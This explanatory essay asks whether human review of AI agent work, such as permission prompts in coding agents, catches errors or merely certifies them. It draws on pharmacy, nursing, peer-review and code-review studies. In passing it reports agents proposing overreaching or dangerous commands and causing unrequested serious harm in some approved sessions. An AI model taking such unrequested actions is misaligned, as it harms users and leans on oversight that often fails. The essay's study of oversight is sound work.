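# Does human review of AI agent work catch errors or merely certify them?

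## What a check is meant to do and how its catch rate is measured

Human review is a safeguard in which a person examines another person's or a machine's work and decides whether it may go ahead. Pharmacies, hospitals and software companies have long relied on it, and developers of AI agents now do too. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions before taking them. How much safety this adds depends on how many of the agent's errors the person notices.

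Every check has a producer, the person or AI system that does the work, and a checker, the person who approves or rejects it. In a pharmacy, for example, the producer is the technician who counts tablets into a bottle and labels it, and the checker is the pharmacist who compares the bottle with the prescription before handing it over.

A programmer might use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, with manual approval switched on. After fixing a bug, the agent proposes to delete a folder of temporary files. The program then displays a permission prompt, which shows the command and waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it. The agent is the producer, the programmer is the checker, and the item to check is one command that appears in the middle of other work.

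People review only some of an agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Any figure for how well people check an agent's actions therefore covers only the actions left for them to decide.

### The arithmetic of approval

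Three rates describe a check. The catch rate, c, is the share of errors in the checked work that the checker detects; the miss rate is 1 − c. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of sound items that the checker rejects. The base rate, p, is the share of checked items that contain an error.

From these follow two more. The approval rate is the share of all items that the checker approves, sound or not. To derive it, pick an item at random. With probability p it contains an error, and the checker then rejects it with probability c. With probability 1 − p it is sound, and the checker rejects it with probability f. The checker approves everything else:

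approval rate = 1 − [pc + (1 − p)f]

The residual error rate is the share of approved items that still contain an error. The approved pile holds the errors that slipped through, p(1 − c), and the sound items that the checker rightly passed, (1 − p)(1 − f). So:

residual error rate = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The denominator equals the approval rate, so it is close to 1 when a checker approves nearly everything. The residual error rate is then close to the base rate times the miss rate.

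Suppose two checkers each review 100,000 items, of which 1% contain an error, and each wrongly rejects 2% of the sound items. Both rates are assumptions, though 1% is plausible for routine work. The National Academies' *Medication Errors* lists studies that found dispensing errors in 0.075% of prescriptions at one mail-order pharmacy, 1.7% in a large study of community pharmacies, and 24% in a small one. One checker catches 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The other catches 79%, a rate measured among professional checkers.

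| | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the work | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the checker rejects | 136 | 790 |
| Errors the checker approves | 864 | 210 |
| Sound items the checker rejects | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Approval rate | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Residual error rate | 0.88% | 0.22% |

The weaker checker lets through four times as many errors, yet the approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. Even that difference would disappear if the weaker checker wrongly rejected 2.7% of sound items instead of 2%.

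Companies can read the approval rate straight from their logs, but it doesn't show how many errors users catch. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 1% of commands were errors, users would approve about 97% of prompts whether they caught every error and wrongly refused 2% of sound commands, or caught no errors and wrongly refused 3% of sound commands.

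If the base rate of errors is known, a high approval rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of items they reject. If 20% of prompts were bad, people who approved 97% of all prompts could have caught at most 15% of the bad ones. Without the base rate, we can't tell from a high approval rate whether review works.

The rejections are more informative. In the example, 6% of the weaker checker's rejections involve a real error, compared with 29% of the stronger checker's. A company could see that difference by having someone re-examine the rejected items, at least where the two groups of users face similar work.

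A check merely certifies when the residual error rate is close to the base rate, so that approved work is about as faulty as unchecked work. In the formula, the two rates are equal when c = f, meaning the checker rejects faulty and sound items at the same rate. A checker who approves everything meets this condition, as does one who rejects one item in fifty at random. If c is lower than f, approved work has a higher error rate than unchecked work.

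There is no sharp line between certifying work and catching its errors. If the base error rate is 1%, a review that leaves a residual rate of 0.88% is close to mere certification, while one that leaves 0.22% is well away from it. EDPS (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, draws a similar distinction, reserving "effective" oversight for human involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" rather than being a symbolic gesture.

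The formula leaves out severity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. A checker who misses fifty harmless slips but stops the deletion of a production database has a very low catch rate, even though they caught the only serious error. When errors differ this much in severity, each level of severity needs its own catch rate.

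### Ability and threshold

A checker can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this problem with a memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but it doesn't show whether the participant remembers all the faces or none of them. The test also needs new faces, just as a test of a checker needs sound items as well as faulty ones.

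Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions on uncertain evidence, separates the two things that a catch rate mixes together. Imagine that every item gives the checker some impression of wrongness. Faulty items look more wrong on average, but the impressions vary, so some sound items look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. The checker has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever lies beyond it. The position of that line is the response threshold: how much evidence the checker needs before calling something an error. Ability is a separate matter. It is the distance between the average impression from faulty items and the average impression from sound ones, in standard deviations. The usual symbol is d′ ("d-prime"), and in the simplest version of the theory

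d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

In the encyclopedia's worked example, one participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise half of the new ones. They remember equally well, with a d′ of about 2.0 for both, but the second says "yes" on weaker evidence. Their percentage-correct scores are 84 and 74, which wrongly suggests that the first has the better memory.

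The formula gives a d′ of about 0.96 for the weaker checker in the table and 2.86 for the stronger. The weaker checker could reach a 79% catch rate just by being more suspicious, but with the same ability they would then reject about 44% of all sound items, which few workplaces would tolerate for long. A checker with the stronger person's ability would also catch only 13.6% of errors if they demanded near-certainty before objecting. A low catch rate reported without a false rejection rate can therefore mean either that people cannot see the errors or that they see something odd and let it pass.

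*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that catch rate alone can be misleading, because a checker that catches nearly every error may also reject most correct work. Five AI models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's stated criteria. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about the care taken in producing it. Catch rates stayed between 99.3% and 100% throughout, but as the detail increased, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

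When a catch rate falls, the false rejection rate helps to show why. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that reviewers who become less able to spot errors catch fewer of them and make more false rejections, whereas reviewers who need stronger evidence before rejecting something do less of both. This test stops working when false rejections are already near zero, because they can't fall much further. Permission prompts come close to this, since people who approve 97% of requests wrongly reject very few.

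What threshold should a checker adopt? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard answer. The checker should call something an error when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β\* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of passing a sound item + cost of a false rejection) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

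With p = 1% and equal stakes on both sides, β\* is 99. The weaker checker's impressions are almost never that strong, so that person should approve practically everything. Even the stronger checker, using the best threshold, should catch only about 43% of errors. A person who approves nearly everything may therefore be lazy, or may be responding sensibly to rare errors and disruptive interruptions. If a miss does far more damage than a needless refusal, the second bracket shrinks and β\* falls with it. When a miss does 99 times as much damage, β\* is 1, and the checker should reject any item that gives an impression more likely to come from a faulty item than from a sound one.

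### Ways of measuring a catch rate

A catch rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total number of errors in the work. Caught errors are easy to count, but the total is hard to determine because it includes errors that nobody noticed. Researchers have four main ways to estimate the total.

The cleanest way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and see whether checkers find them. Researchers then know exactly how many errors there were to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, and partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm.

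This precision comes at the expense of realism. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own at risk. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

The choice of seeds matters at least as much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also showed people unwanted agent actions at permission prompts. In the version with a human in the loop, participants approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, for a catch rate of about 60%. This is more than four times Anthropic's figure for what looks like the same job. The participants, tasks and planted actions all differed, and the two results don't show which difference caused the gap. A seeded catch rate applies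 only to the seeds and setting tested. Chen and colleagues note that the evidence against each of their planted errors was always on the screen, so their near-perfect catch rates don't show how often reviewers catch concealed errors.

Small numbers of seeds cause another problem, because a checker may find them all, and an observed catch rate of 100% makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction, which adds half a catch to the top of the fraction and one error to the bottom. Five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

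Direct observation by a second examiner uses real errors instead. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a review of hospital studies, describes the procedure for nurses: an observer follows the nurse, writes down every dose given and compares the notes with the prescriptions. To measure a checker in the same way, the second examiner goes through the items that the checker has already approved and counts the errors still in them. The errors then occur at their natural frequency and in their natural variety. But the second examiner misses some too, and every error that both people miss drops out of the denominator. If the second examiner finds a share s of the errors that the checker missed, the measured catch rate is

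c / [c + s(1 − c)]

which is always too high unless s is 1. With a true catch rate of 50% and a second examiner who finds 80% of the rest, the study would report 56%.

Observation studies can also underestimate error rates because facilities choose whether to take part. The National Academies describe a study of 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities in which another 26 declined to participate. Most gave no reason, but many of those that did were worried about poor scores. The researchers concluded that the error rates they found were probably a lower bound.

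The third way is to wait for some of the missed errors to come to light through a crash, a complaint or an audit. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft developer recalled in an interview an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the codebase. Waiting takes little effort and finds errors that mattered to somebody, but it finds only those that cause visible trouble soon enough for someone to trace it back to them.

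A deliberate search through old records works better, if the sample is fair. Anthropic had a model re-grade real coding sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions. But Anthropic's safety system had already flagged every session in that sample, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary sessions. It also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because there is no matching count of the harmful actions that users refused.

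Incident reports are the weakest source. They depend on someone knowing that an error happened, and a checker who missed the error doesn't. People who do know may still keep quiet because of time pressure, fear of punishment or the lack of any visible benefit, according to the National Academies. In one study they cite, three methods together found 617 cases of harm from medicines. Chart review found 65% of them, automated surveillance 45% and voluntary reporting 4%. Only 12% appeared in both the chart review and the automated surveillance, so those two methods largely found different events, and there were presumably others that neither found. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which covers 28 studies that compared methods, also finds that incident reports detect the fewest problems, while direct observation detects the most.

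If reports revealed 4% of what a checker missed (s = 4% in the formula above), a true catch rate of 13.6% would be estimated as 80%. An organisation that judged its reviewers by later complaints could mistake the weaker checker in the table for the stronger one.

### What review does besides catching errors

Software teams have the best-documented reasons for checking each other's work. They usually do this through code review. A programmer proposes a set of changes, called a pull request on many platforms, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the shared codebase.

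Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the top reason for doing code review for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Comments on tidying and improving the code were twice as common. The interviews suggested that reviewers found few deep errors because doing so requires understanding the change, which was the hardest part of reviewing.

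The 14% is a share of comments, not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. The same limit applies to a survey of 44 Google developers in *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Only 2 said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug, though all 44 called code review at Google valuable.

The early employee who introduced review at Google told the researchers that its main aim was to make programmers write code that others could understand. It was also meant to ensure that more than one person knew each part of the system. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers see clearly more files through reviewing and editing than through editing alone. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a result that information can reach up to 85% of the participating developers after about three reviews.

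*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for letting coding agents replace human inspection, partly by citing earlier findings that review at Microsoft rarely catches deep defects. A poor catch rate is a weak reason to drop review if its main benefit is spreading knowledge, but that benefit may shrink when an AI system writes the code. Newman and colleagues surveyed Microsoft developers in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered, 62% said that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author than it used to, and 50% found it less useful for learning new ways to code. They were split on whether review still helped them keep up with the codebase, with 43% saying it helped less and 38% disagreeing.

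Review can also deter carelessness. In *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017), a team reported after four months of compulsory review that the practice reminded programmers that others would see their code, and that quality had visibly improved. Deterrence affects p in the formula, so measuring c does not capture it. Even a checker who catches few errors can improve the approved work if the producer takes more care because of the review.

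With agents, the effect may be reversed, so that a reviewer's presence makes the author less careful, which would raise p. A developer in the study by Newman and colleagues described coworkers who push out whatever the agent wrote and expect other people to be "the checks and balances". Survey respondents also reported more authors who could not explain their own changes.

The last purpose of a check is to establish who is responsible for the result. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to change the code secretly, and Newman and colleagues note that the Debian software project requires human review of every pull request partly because a human must be responsible. An approval serves this purpose even if the approver read nothing, because it still puts their name on the record. Gaube and colleagues consider badly designed oversight most dangerous when it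 gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. One of the Microsoft developers already saw responsibility shifting to the reviewers, with "zero responsibility on the authors".

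## How many errors a single professional checker catches

Measured catch rates for a single checker range from 0% to about 85%. People who check medicines and spreadsheets mostly catch between 55% and 80% of errors, while reviewers of manuscripts and code often catch a third or less. Profession explains only part of the range, because the catch rates of ten nurses in one simulated clinic spanned all of it, depending on the kind of error.

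### Medicines

The largest count of real errors comes from a hospital pharmacy where pharmacists check the doses that technicians fill. Jennifer Cina and colleagues observed that work for seven months, and AHRQ, a US government health research agency, summarizes their results in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*. The technicians made errors in 5,075 of the 140,755 doses they filled, or 3.6%. The pharmacists caught 4,016 of those errors, or 79%, which is the stronger checker's catch rate in the earlier table. They missed the other 1,059, so about 0.75% of the doses would have left the pharmacy with an error. Even if the researchers overlooked a fifth of the errors the pharmacists missed, the true catch rate would still be about 75%, so this check clearly did more than certify the technicians' work.

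Of the 1,059 missed errors, 249 could have harmed a patient, including 70 that could have caused serious harm and 2 that could have been fatal. AHRQ also mentions 26 potentially life-threatening dispensing errors but doesn't specify whether that number includes the ones the pharmacists caught. If it does, they caught 24 of the 26 (92%), a higher share than they caught of the other errors.

An even higher estimate, for community pharmacies in England and Wales, is that pharmacists catch 85% of about 134,000 dispensing errors a year before the patient gets the medicine. The 85% figure is too high unless somebody re-examined the medicines that pharmacists had approved.

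Pharmacists also check the doctor's prescription itself for errors. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2013) tested 57 hospital pharmacies with fictitious patients whose records contained 40 planted errors, such as wrong doses, duplicate medicines and drugs that interact badly. Staff detected 59% of the errors and handled 57% correctly, so almost all the failures came from not noticing an error rather than from mishandling one. Most of the pharmacies had software that screens prescriptions, so the 59% reflects the combined performance of staff and software.

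The widest spread in catch rates comes from a simulated chemotherapy clinic. Ten nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps that an actor playing a colleague had set up. They also had their own patients to look after, and actors kept interrupting them. Each nurse did half the checks with the hospital's existing checklist and half with a revised one.

| Planted error | Existing checklist | Revised checklist |
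|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the pump | 51 of 60 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label differs from the doctor's order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order unsuitable for this patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

(The researchers print the first figure as 90%, but 51 of 60 is 85%.)

A newer simulation with different errors produced rates in the middle of that range. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of hospital staff in Lausanne to prepare and give morphine to a mannequin. Of the pairs, 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the medical record, 63% that the bottle had expired, 55% that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and 55% that the record listed an opioid allergy. These rates are for two people, so one person would probably do no better. The pairs also prepared the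 dose themselves, so they weren't only checking someone else's work.

### Manuscripts, code and spreadsheets

Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a manuscript before a journal publishes it, catch far fewer errors than pharmacists. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent all three to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Training some of the reviewers during the study had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may improve error detection only slightly.

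In an earlier trial in 1998, Godlee and her colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report commented on about two of them on average. Reviewers seem to do no better with real faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a finding that they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

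Code inspectors working alone do about as well as peer reviewers. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites two 1990 reports in which a single inspector found 26% and 33% of the errors. Newer experiments often use security flaws because researchers can plant them precisely. In one, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws, and nobody found all seven.

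Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether 146 developers would notice that code for managing employees' holidays failed to check users' input. For 80 of them, the unchecked input went straight into a database query, which lets an attacker insert commands. Of these, 52 (65%) found the flaw, a textbook one called SQL injection. The other 66 saw a version that accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, which 76 of the 146 developers (52%) noticed.

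In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two flaws in 160 lines of code for registering users. One wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords into an error log. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of 33 developers simply asked to review the code, one (3%) found the logged passwords and seven (21%) found the MD5 flaw. Of another 41 who were told that the researchers were interested in security, 19 (46%) found the logged passwords and 25 (61%) found the MD5 flaw.

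Spreadsheet inspectors fall between these groups and the pharmacists. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63%. Eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants in total found the same rate. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, singled out cell-by-cell inspection among the proposed remedies and warned that some easier methods were unlikely to work. In laboratory studies, people who build spreadsheets alone get about 3.9% of cells wrong. If an inspector then catches 63% of those errors, about 1.4% of cells are still wrong, or one or two in a spreadsheet of 100 cells.

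| Work checked | Checkers | Errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled doses (AHRQ) | Pharmacists at one hospital | 5,075 real errors | 79% |
| Prescriptions (Beex-Oosterhuis and colleagues) | Staff of 57 pharmacies, mostly with software | 40 planted | 59% |
| Infusion pumps in a simulated clinic | 10 nurses | Planted, four types | 0% to 85% |
| Morphine dose (Hannou and colleagues) | 86 pairs of hospital staff | 4 planted | 55% to 63% |
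| Manuscripts (Schroter and colleagues) | 607 peer reviewers | 9 major ones planted in each | 29% to 33% |
| Manuscript (Godlee) | 221 peer reviewers | 8 planted | About 25% |
| Code, familiar flaw (Braz and colleagues, 2021) | 80 developers | 1 planted | 65% |
| Code, less familiar flaw (Braz and colleagues, 2021) | 66 developers | 1 planted | 21% |
| Code, ordinary request (Braz and colleagues, 2022) | 33 developers | 2 planted | 3% and 21% |
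| Code, request to look for security flaws (Braz and colleagues, 2022) | 41 developers | 2 planted | 46% and 61% |
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | 60 students | 8 planted | 63% |

### Looking and recognising

To catch an error, a checker has to look at the feature that is wrong and then recognise that it is wrong. The catch rate is therefore a product:

catch rate = (share of errors the checker looks at) × (share of those the checker recognises)

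The nurses' results for wrong patients show how much it can matter whether a checker makes the necessary comparison at all. Nurses caught 80% of these errors with the revised checklist and 15% with the existing one. Suppose that nurses always compared the patient's armband with the medicine label when using the revised checklist, and that they were equally good at recognising a mismatch with either checklist. Then they made the comparison only about 19% of the time with the existing checklist. This fits what the researchers had seen in the real clinic, where nurses did not routinely check identity.

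Braz and colleagues came closer to measuring the two factors separately. After the first review, they told the developers that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let anyone who had missed it look again. Another 13 developers then found the SQL injection, for a total of 65 out of 80, or 81%. These 13 could already recognise the flaw, and most said they had only needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the negative number. Only 7 more developers found that flaw, for a total of 21 out of 66, or 32%. The other 45 missed it even after the warning, and some of them mistook the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

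The later experiment on logged passwords and MD5 also suggests that many reviewers never look for security flaws. The reported eightfold increase from mentioning security is in the odds of catching a flaw. The catch rate itself roughly tripled for MD5 and rose about fifteenfold for the logged passwords, though only one developer caught the passwords without a security instruction. Developers who received no such instruction most often said they missed the logged passwords because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. One who missed the MD5 flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

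### What makes an error recognisable

Errors are easiest to recognize when the checker can compare the work with a visible standard. A pharmacist checking a bottle against a prescription needs to pay attention, but doesn't need to know why the doctor chose that drug. Without such a standard, the checker has to reason out the right answer before comparing the work with it.

The chemotherapy nurses did both kinds of checking within the same few minutes. They caught at least 80% of wrong pump settings, which they could compare with a label. They caught none of the orders that were unsuitable for the patient, which they could recognise only from what they knew about chemotherapy and that patient. They had only thirty chances to catch such an order with each checklist, which is a small sample, but zero out of thirty is far below any of the other results.

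Checkers can miss many errors even when they can see all the information they need. The pairs of staff in Lausanne missed about 40% of the planted errors, although the evidence was on the wristband, the bottle or the screen. Which errors they noticed depended partly on their job. Physicians spotted the documented allergy more often than nurses and healthcare assistants did (75% against 47% of pairs), while the nurses and assistants more often spotted the expired bottle (69% against 46%). People asked to check everything may mainly check what their own work has taught them to worry about.

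Errors of omission should be especially hard to recognise because nothing on the page looks wrong. Peer reviewers found a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, which were mostly omissions of information readers need, compared with 25% to 33% of planted errors. This gap is weak evidence because the papers and reviewers differed.

The two security flaws in the holiday code make a better comparison, because both were missing checks on the user's input and the same kind of fix would repair either one. Three times as many developers found the SQL injection flaw as found the missing check for negative numbers. SQL injection leaves a pattern in the code that developers have seen in textbooks, while the other flaw leaves nothing familiar, so an omission is apparently much easier to find when it leaves a recognisable trace.

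With the logged passwords, by contrast, nothing was missing and the faulty line was on the screen. Only one developer in 33 caught it without a hint, so reviewers can miss even a visible error when they are reading for something else.

When 59 experienced professionals tested the same small program, the number of errors each one found varied enormously. Years of experience may not explain the variation. In the holiday-code experiment, developers who often reviewed code, or who thought about security when writing their own, were more likely to find the flaw, but years of professional experience made no significant difference.

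### The wording of checklists

Adding one line to a chemotherapy checklist raised the share of wrong-patient errors that nurses caught from 15% to 80%. The line was an instruction to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the medicine label. The existing form had a similar instruction, but only in the text at the top, and nurses often skipped it. Nurses had to walk to the bedside for the extra step, but the average check took no longer than before.

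Vaguer instructions helped much less. Both checklists included a step to compare the label with the doctor's order, but neither listed which details to compare, and nurses caught only about half of those mismatches. The revised checklist also included a step to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but nurses caught none of the orders that didn't.

The researchers also reordered the items on the form so that nurses would read the settings off the pump before they saw the order, hoping to stop them from seeing what they expected to see. The catch rate for wrong settings still did not improve. The researchers later realised that the same bias could also operate when the nurse compared the completed form with the order.

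Checklists did not measurably help developers. Braz and colleagues gave 35 developers a 22-item security checklist and another 41 a seven-item list tailored to the code. Both lists included items that pointed to the planted flaws. With either list, 46% of developers found the logged passwords, the same share as among those who were only told to look for security flaws. The MD5 flaw was found by 57% with the long list, 68% with the tailored one, and 61% with the instruction alone. (The published figure for the tailored list is also 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the nurses'.

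One likely reason is that the plain instruction had already prompted the developers to look, as the armband line prompted the nurses. The tasks also differ. With the armband line, a nurse checks whether the information in two named places matches. To answer a question about sensitive information in error messages, a developer has to search 160 lines of code and judge what they find.

Results from other fields fit this explanation but don't prove it. Cochrane concludes that emails reminding peer reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the published papers are. In the Dutch pharmacies, by contrast, staff who checked children's doses by hand had about twice the odds of handling an error correctly, and technicians who followed protocols had 1.3 times the odds. But the pharmacies with these practices may have been more careful in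 other ways.

### Planted errors and observed checkers

Most of the rates in the table come from planted errors, which can be easier or harder to catch than real ones, depending on how researchers choose them. The Dutch panel picked errors that were relevant and unequivocal, and two security engineers were able to find both flaws in a check before the password experiment. Everyday work also contains ambiguous errors, so these choices probably raise the catch rate. The Lausanne study based its errors on incidents that staff had reported in the same department. Errors in incident reports have often already got past somebody, which makes them harder to catch than average.

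Planted errors are also far more common than real ones. In the simulated clinic, the nurses faced 130 errors in 70 pump checks with each checklist, nearly two per pump. The hospital pharmacists faced one error in about 28 doses. People who keep finding errors learn to expect more, and people who rarely see one, such as radiologists reading mammograms, tend to miss a larger share.

Checkers might be more careful when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Godlee and her colleagues tested this by including some reviewers who did not know they were in a study, and found no significant differences between any of the groups. In another trial of peer review, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also saw no apparent Hawthorne effect. These results are reassuring about peer review, where people read alone and in their own time even during a trial, but they are weaker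 evidence about nurses working behind a one-way mirror.

Who drops out of a study may matter more. In the holiday-code experiment, Braz and colleagues excluded people who had skipped or skimmed the first review. In the password experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the link never finished, and the researchers removed 15 more whose reviews they judged invalid. Only 53% of the reviewers in the 1998 peer-review trial sent in a report. Excluding careless reviewers makes sense for measuring what people can find when they try, but a workplace also has people who skim and approve, so its catch rate will be lower than the published one. The gap could be large for permission prompts, if many users click through by reflex as Anthropic suspects.

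The rates are also per error, while an approver usually accepts or rejects a whole item. Suppose an inspector has a 63% chance of catching each of eight errors in a spreadsheet, independently of the others. The inspector is almost certain to catch at least one and so have a reason to send the spreadsheet back. But the chance of catching all eight is only about 2.5%, so if the producer fixes only what the inspector marked, the spreadsheet will almost certainly still be wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who catches a third of major errors may find enough to reject a paper that has several, but would miss a single fatal flaw two times out of three.

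Noticing a fault and objecting to the work are also separate steps. In the 1998 trial, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names commented on about as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high. The difference is only just statistically significant. If the effect is real, hiding the names raised reviewers' threshold for rejection without changing their ability to see faults. The jump in catch rates after developers heard the word "security" may also partly reflect a lower threshold for objecting.

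### The closest match for agent review

Reviewing an agent's finished code is a form of code inspection, so the code figures are a natural starting point. Judging by those figures, a lone reviewer will find perhaps 20% to 65% of flaws, with higher rates for familiar flaws and for reviewers who know what kind of problem to look for. The rate could be close to zero for a kind of flaw the reviewer isn't thinking about.

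Approving single actions is harder to classify. Sometimes the user has a visible standard to check against. For example, someone who asked the agent to change one file can see that a command is about to change a different one. Some commands are also recognisably dangerous, as SQL injection is to someone trained to spot it. The two permission-prompt experiments described earlier used unwanted actions of roughly these kinds, but their catch rates were still only 13.6% and about 60%.

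Many commands can't be judged from their text alone. A coding agent's command to delete a folder of temporary files looks the same whether the folder holds rubbish or the only copy of somebody's data. The programmer has to know what is in the folder and work out whether the task requires deleting it. The chemotherapy nurses faced a similar question, whether the order was right for this patient, and caught none of those errors. The pharmacists' 79% is therefore a poor forecast of how many errors users will catch at permission prompts. Pharmacists could compare each dose with a prescription, while an agent's user usually has only their own request, which describes the result they want and seldom the commands that should produce it.

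The checklist results suggest a modest improvement. A prompt could show the folder the user mentioned next to the folder the command would delete, so the user can compare the two. Based on the nurses' results, this should help more than a general warning to be careful, at least for mistakes the comparison can reveal.

When an agent omits a step, such as making a backup or running the tests, it doesn't ask for permission, so the user has no prompt to refuse. The user can still catch the omission when the next command appears, but only if they have kept track of what should have come before it.

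## Why rare errors are missed more often

Catch rates measured with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from visual search tasks, such as deciding whether an X-ray of a suitcase shows a knife.

### The basic finding

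In a 2005 laboratory experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people with no special training to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate quadrupled when the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that false rejections, which psychologists call false alarms, also became less common.

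Wolfe and other colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, says the screeners checked five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. They were better at spotting the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could also have produced this lasting improvement, but Chen and Howe note that the screeners became readier to call something a threat, which practice doesn't obviously explain.

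Real threats are rarer than the targets most laboratories can test, because a study at 0.1% prevalence needs a thousand images for each target. A baggage-screening game can test such rare targets because it has a great many players. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare targets were different objects from the common ones, so some of the gap may be because they were harder to recognise. If rarity explains most of it, detection depends on how often each kind of threat appears, and a screener who regularly finds water bottles may still be unprepared for a bomb.

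### What changes when targets are rare

Many of these experiments use a simpler task, in which people look for a T among Ls drawn to resemble it. This kind of search can fail at three points.

When people search for a T, knowing what it looks like guides their eyes towards shapes that share its features, so they usually look at it sooner than if they searched at random. This guidance seems to weaken when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies in which people took longer to look at the target when targets were rare.

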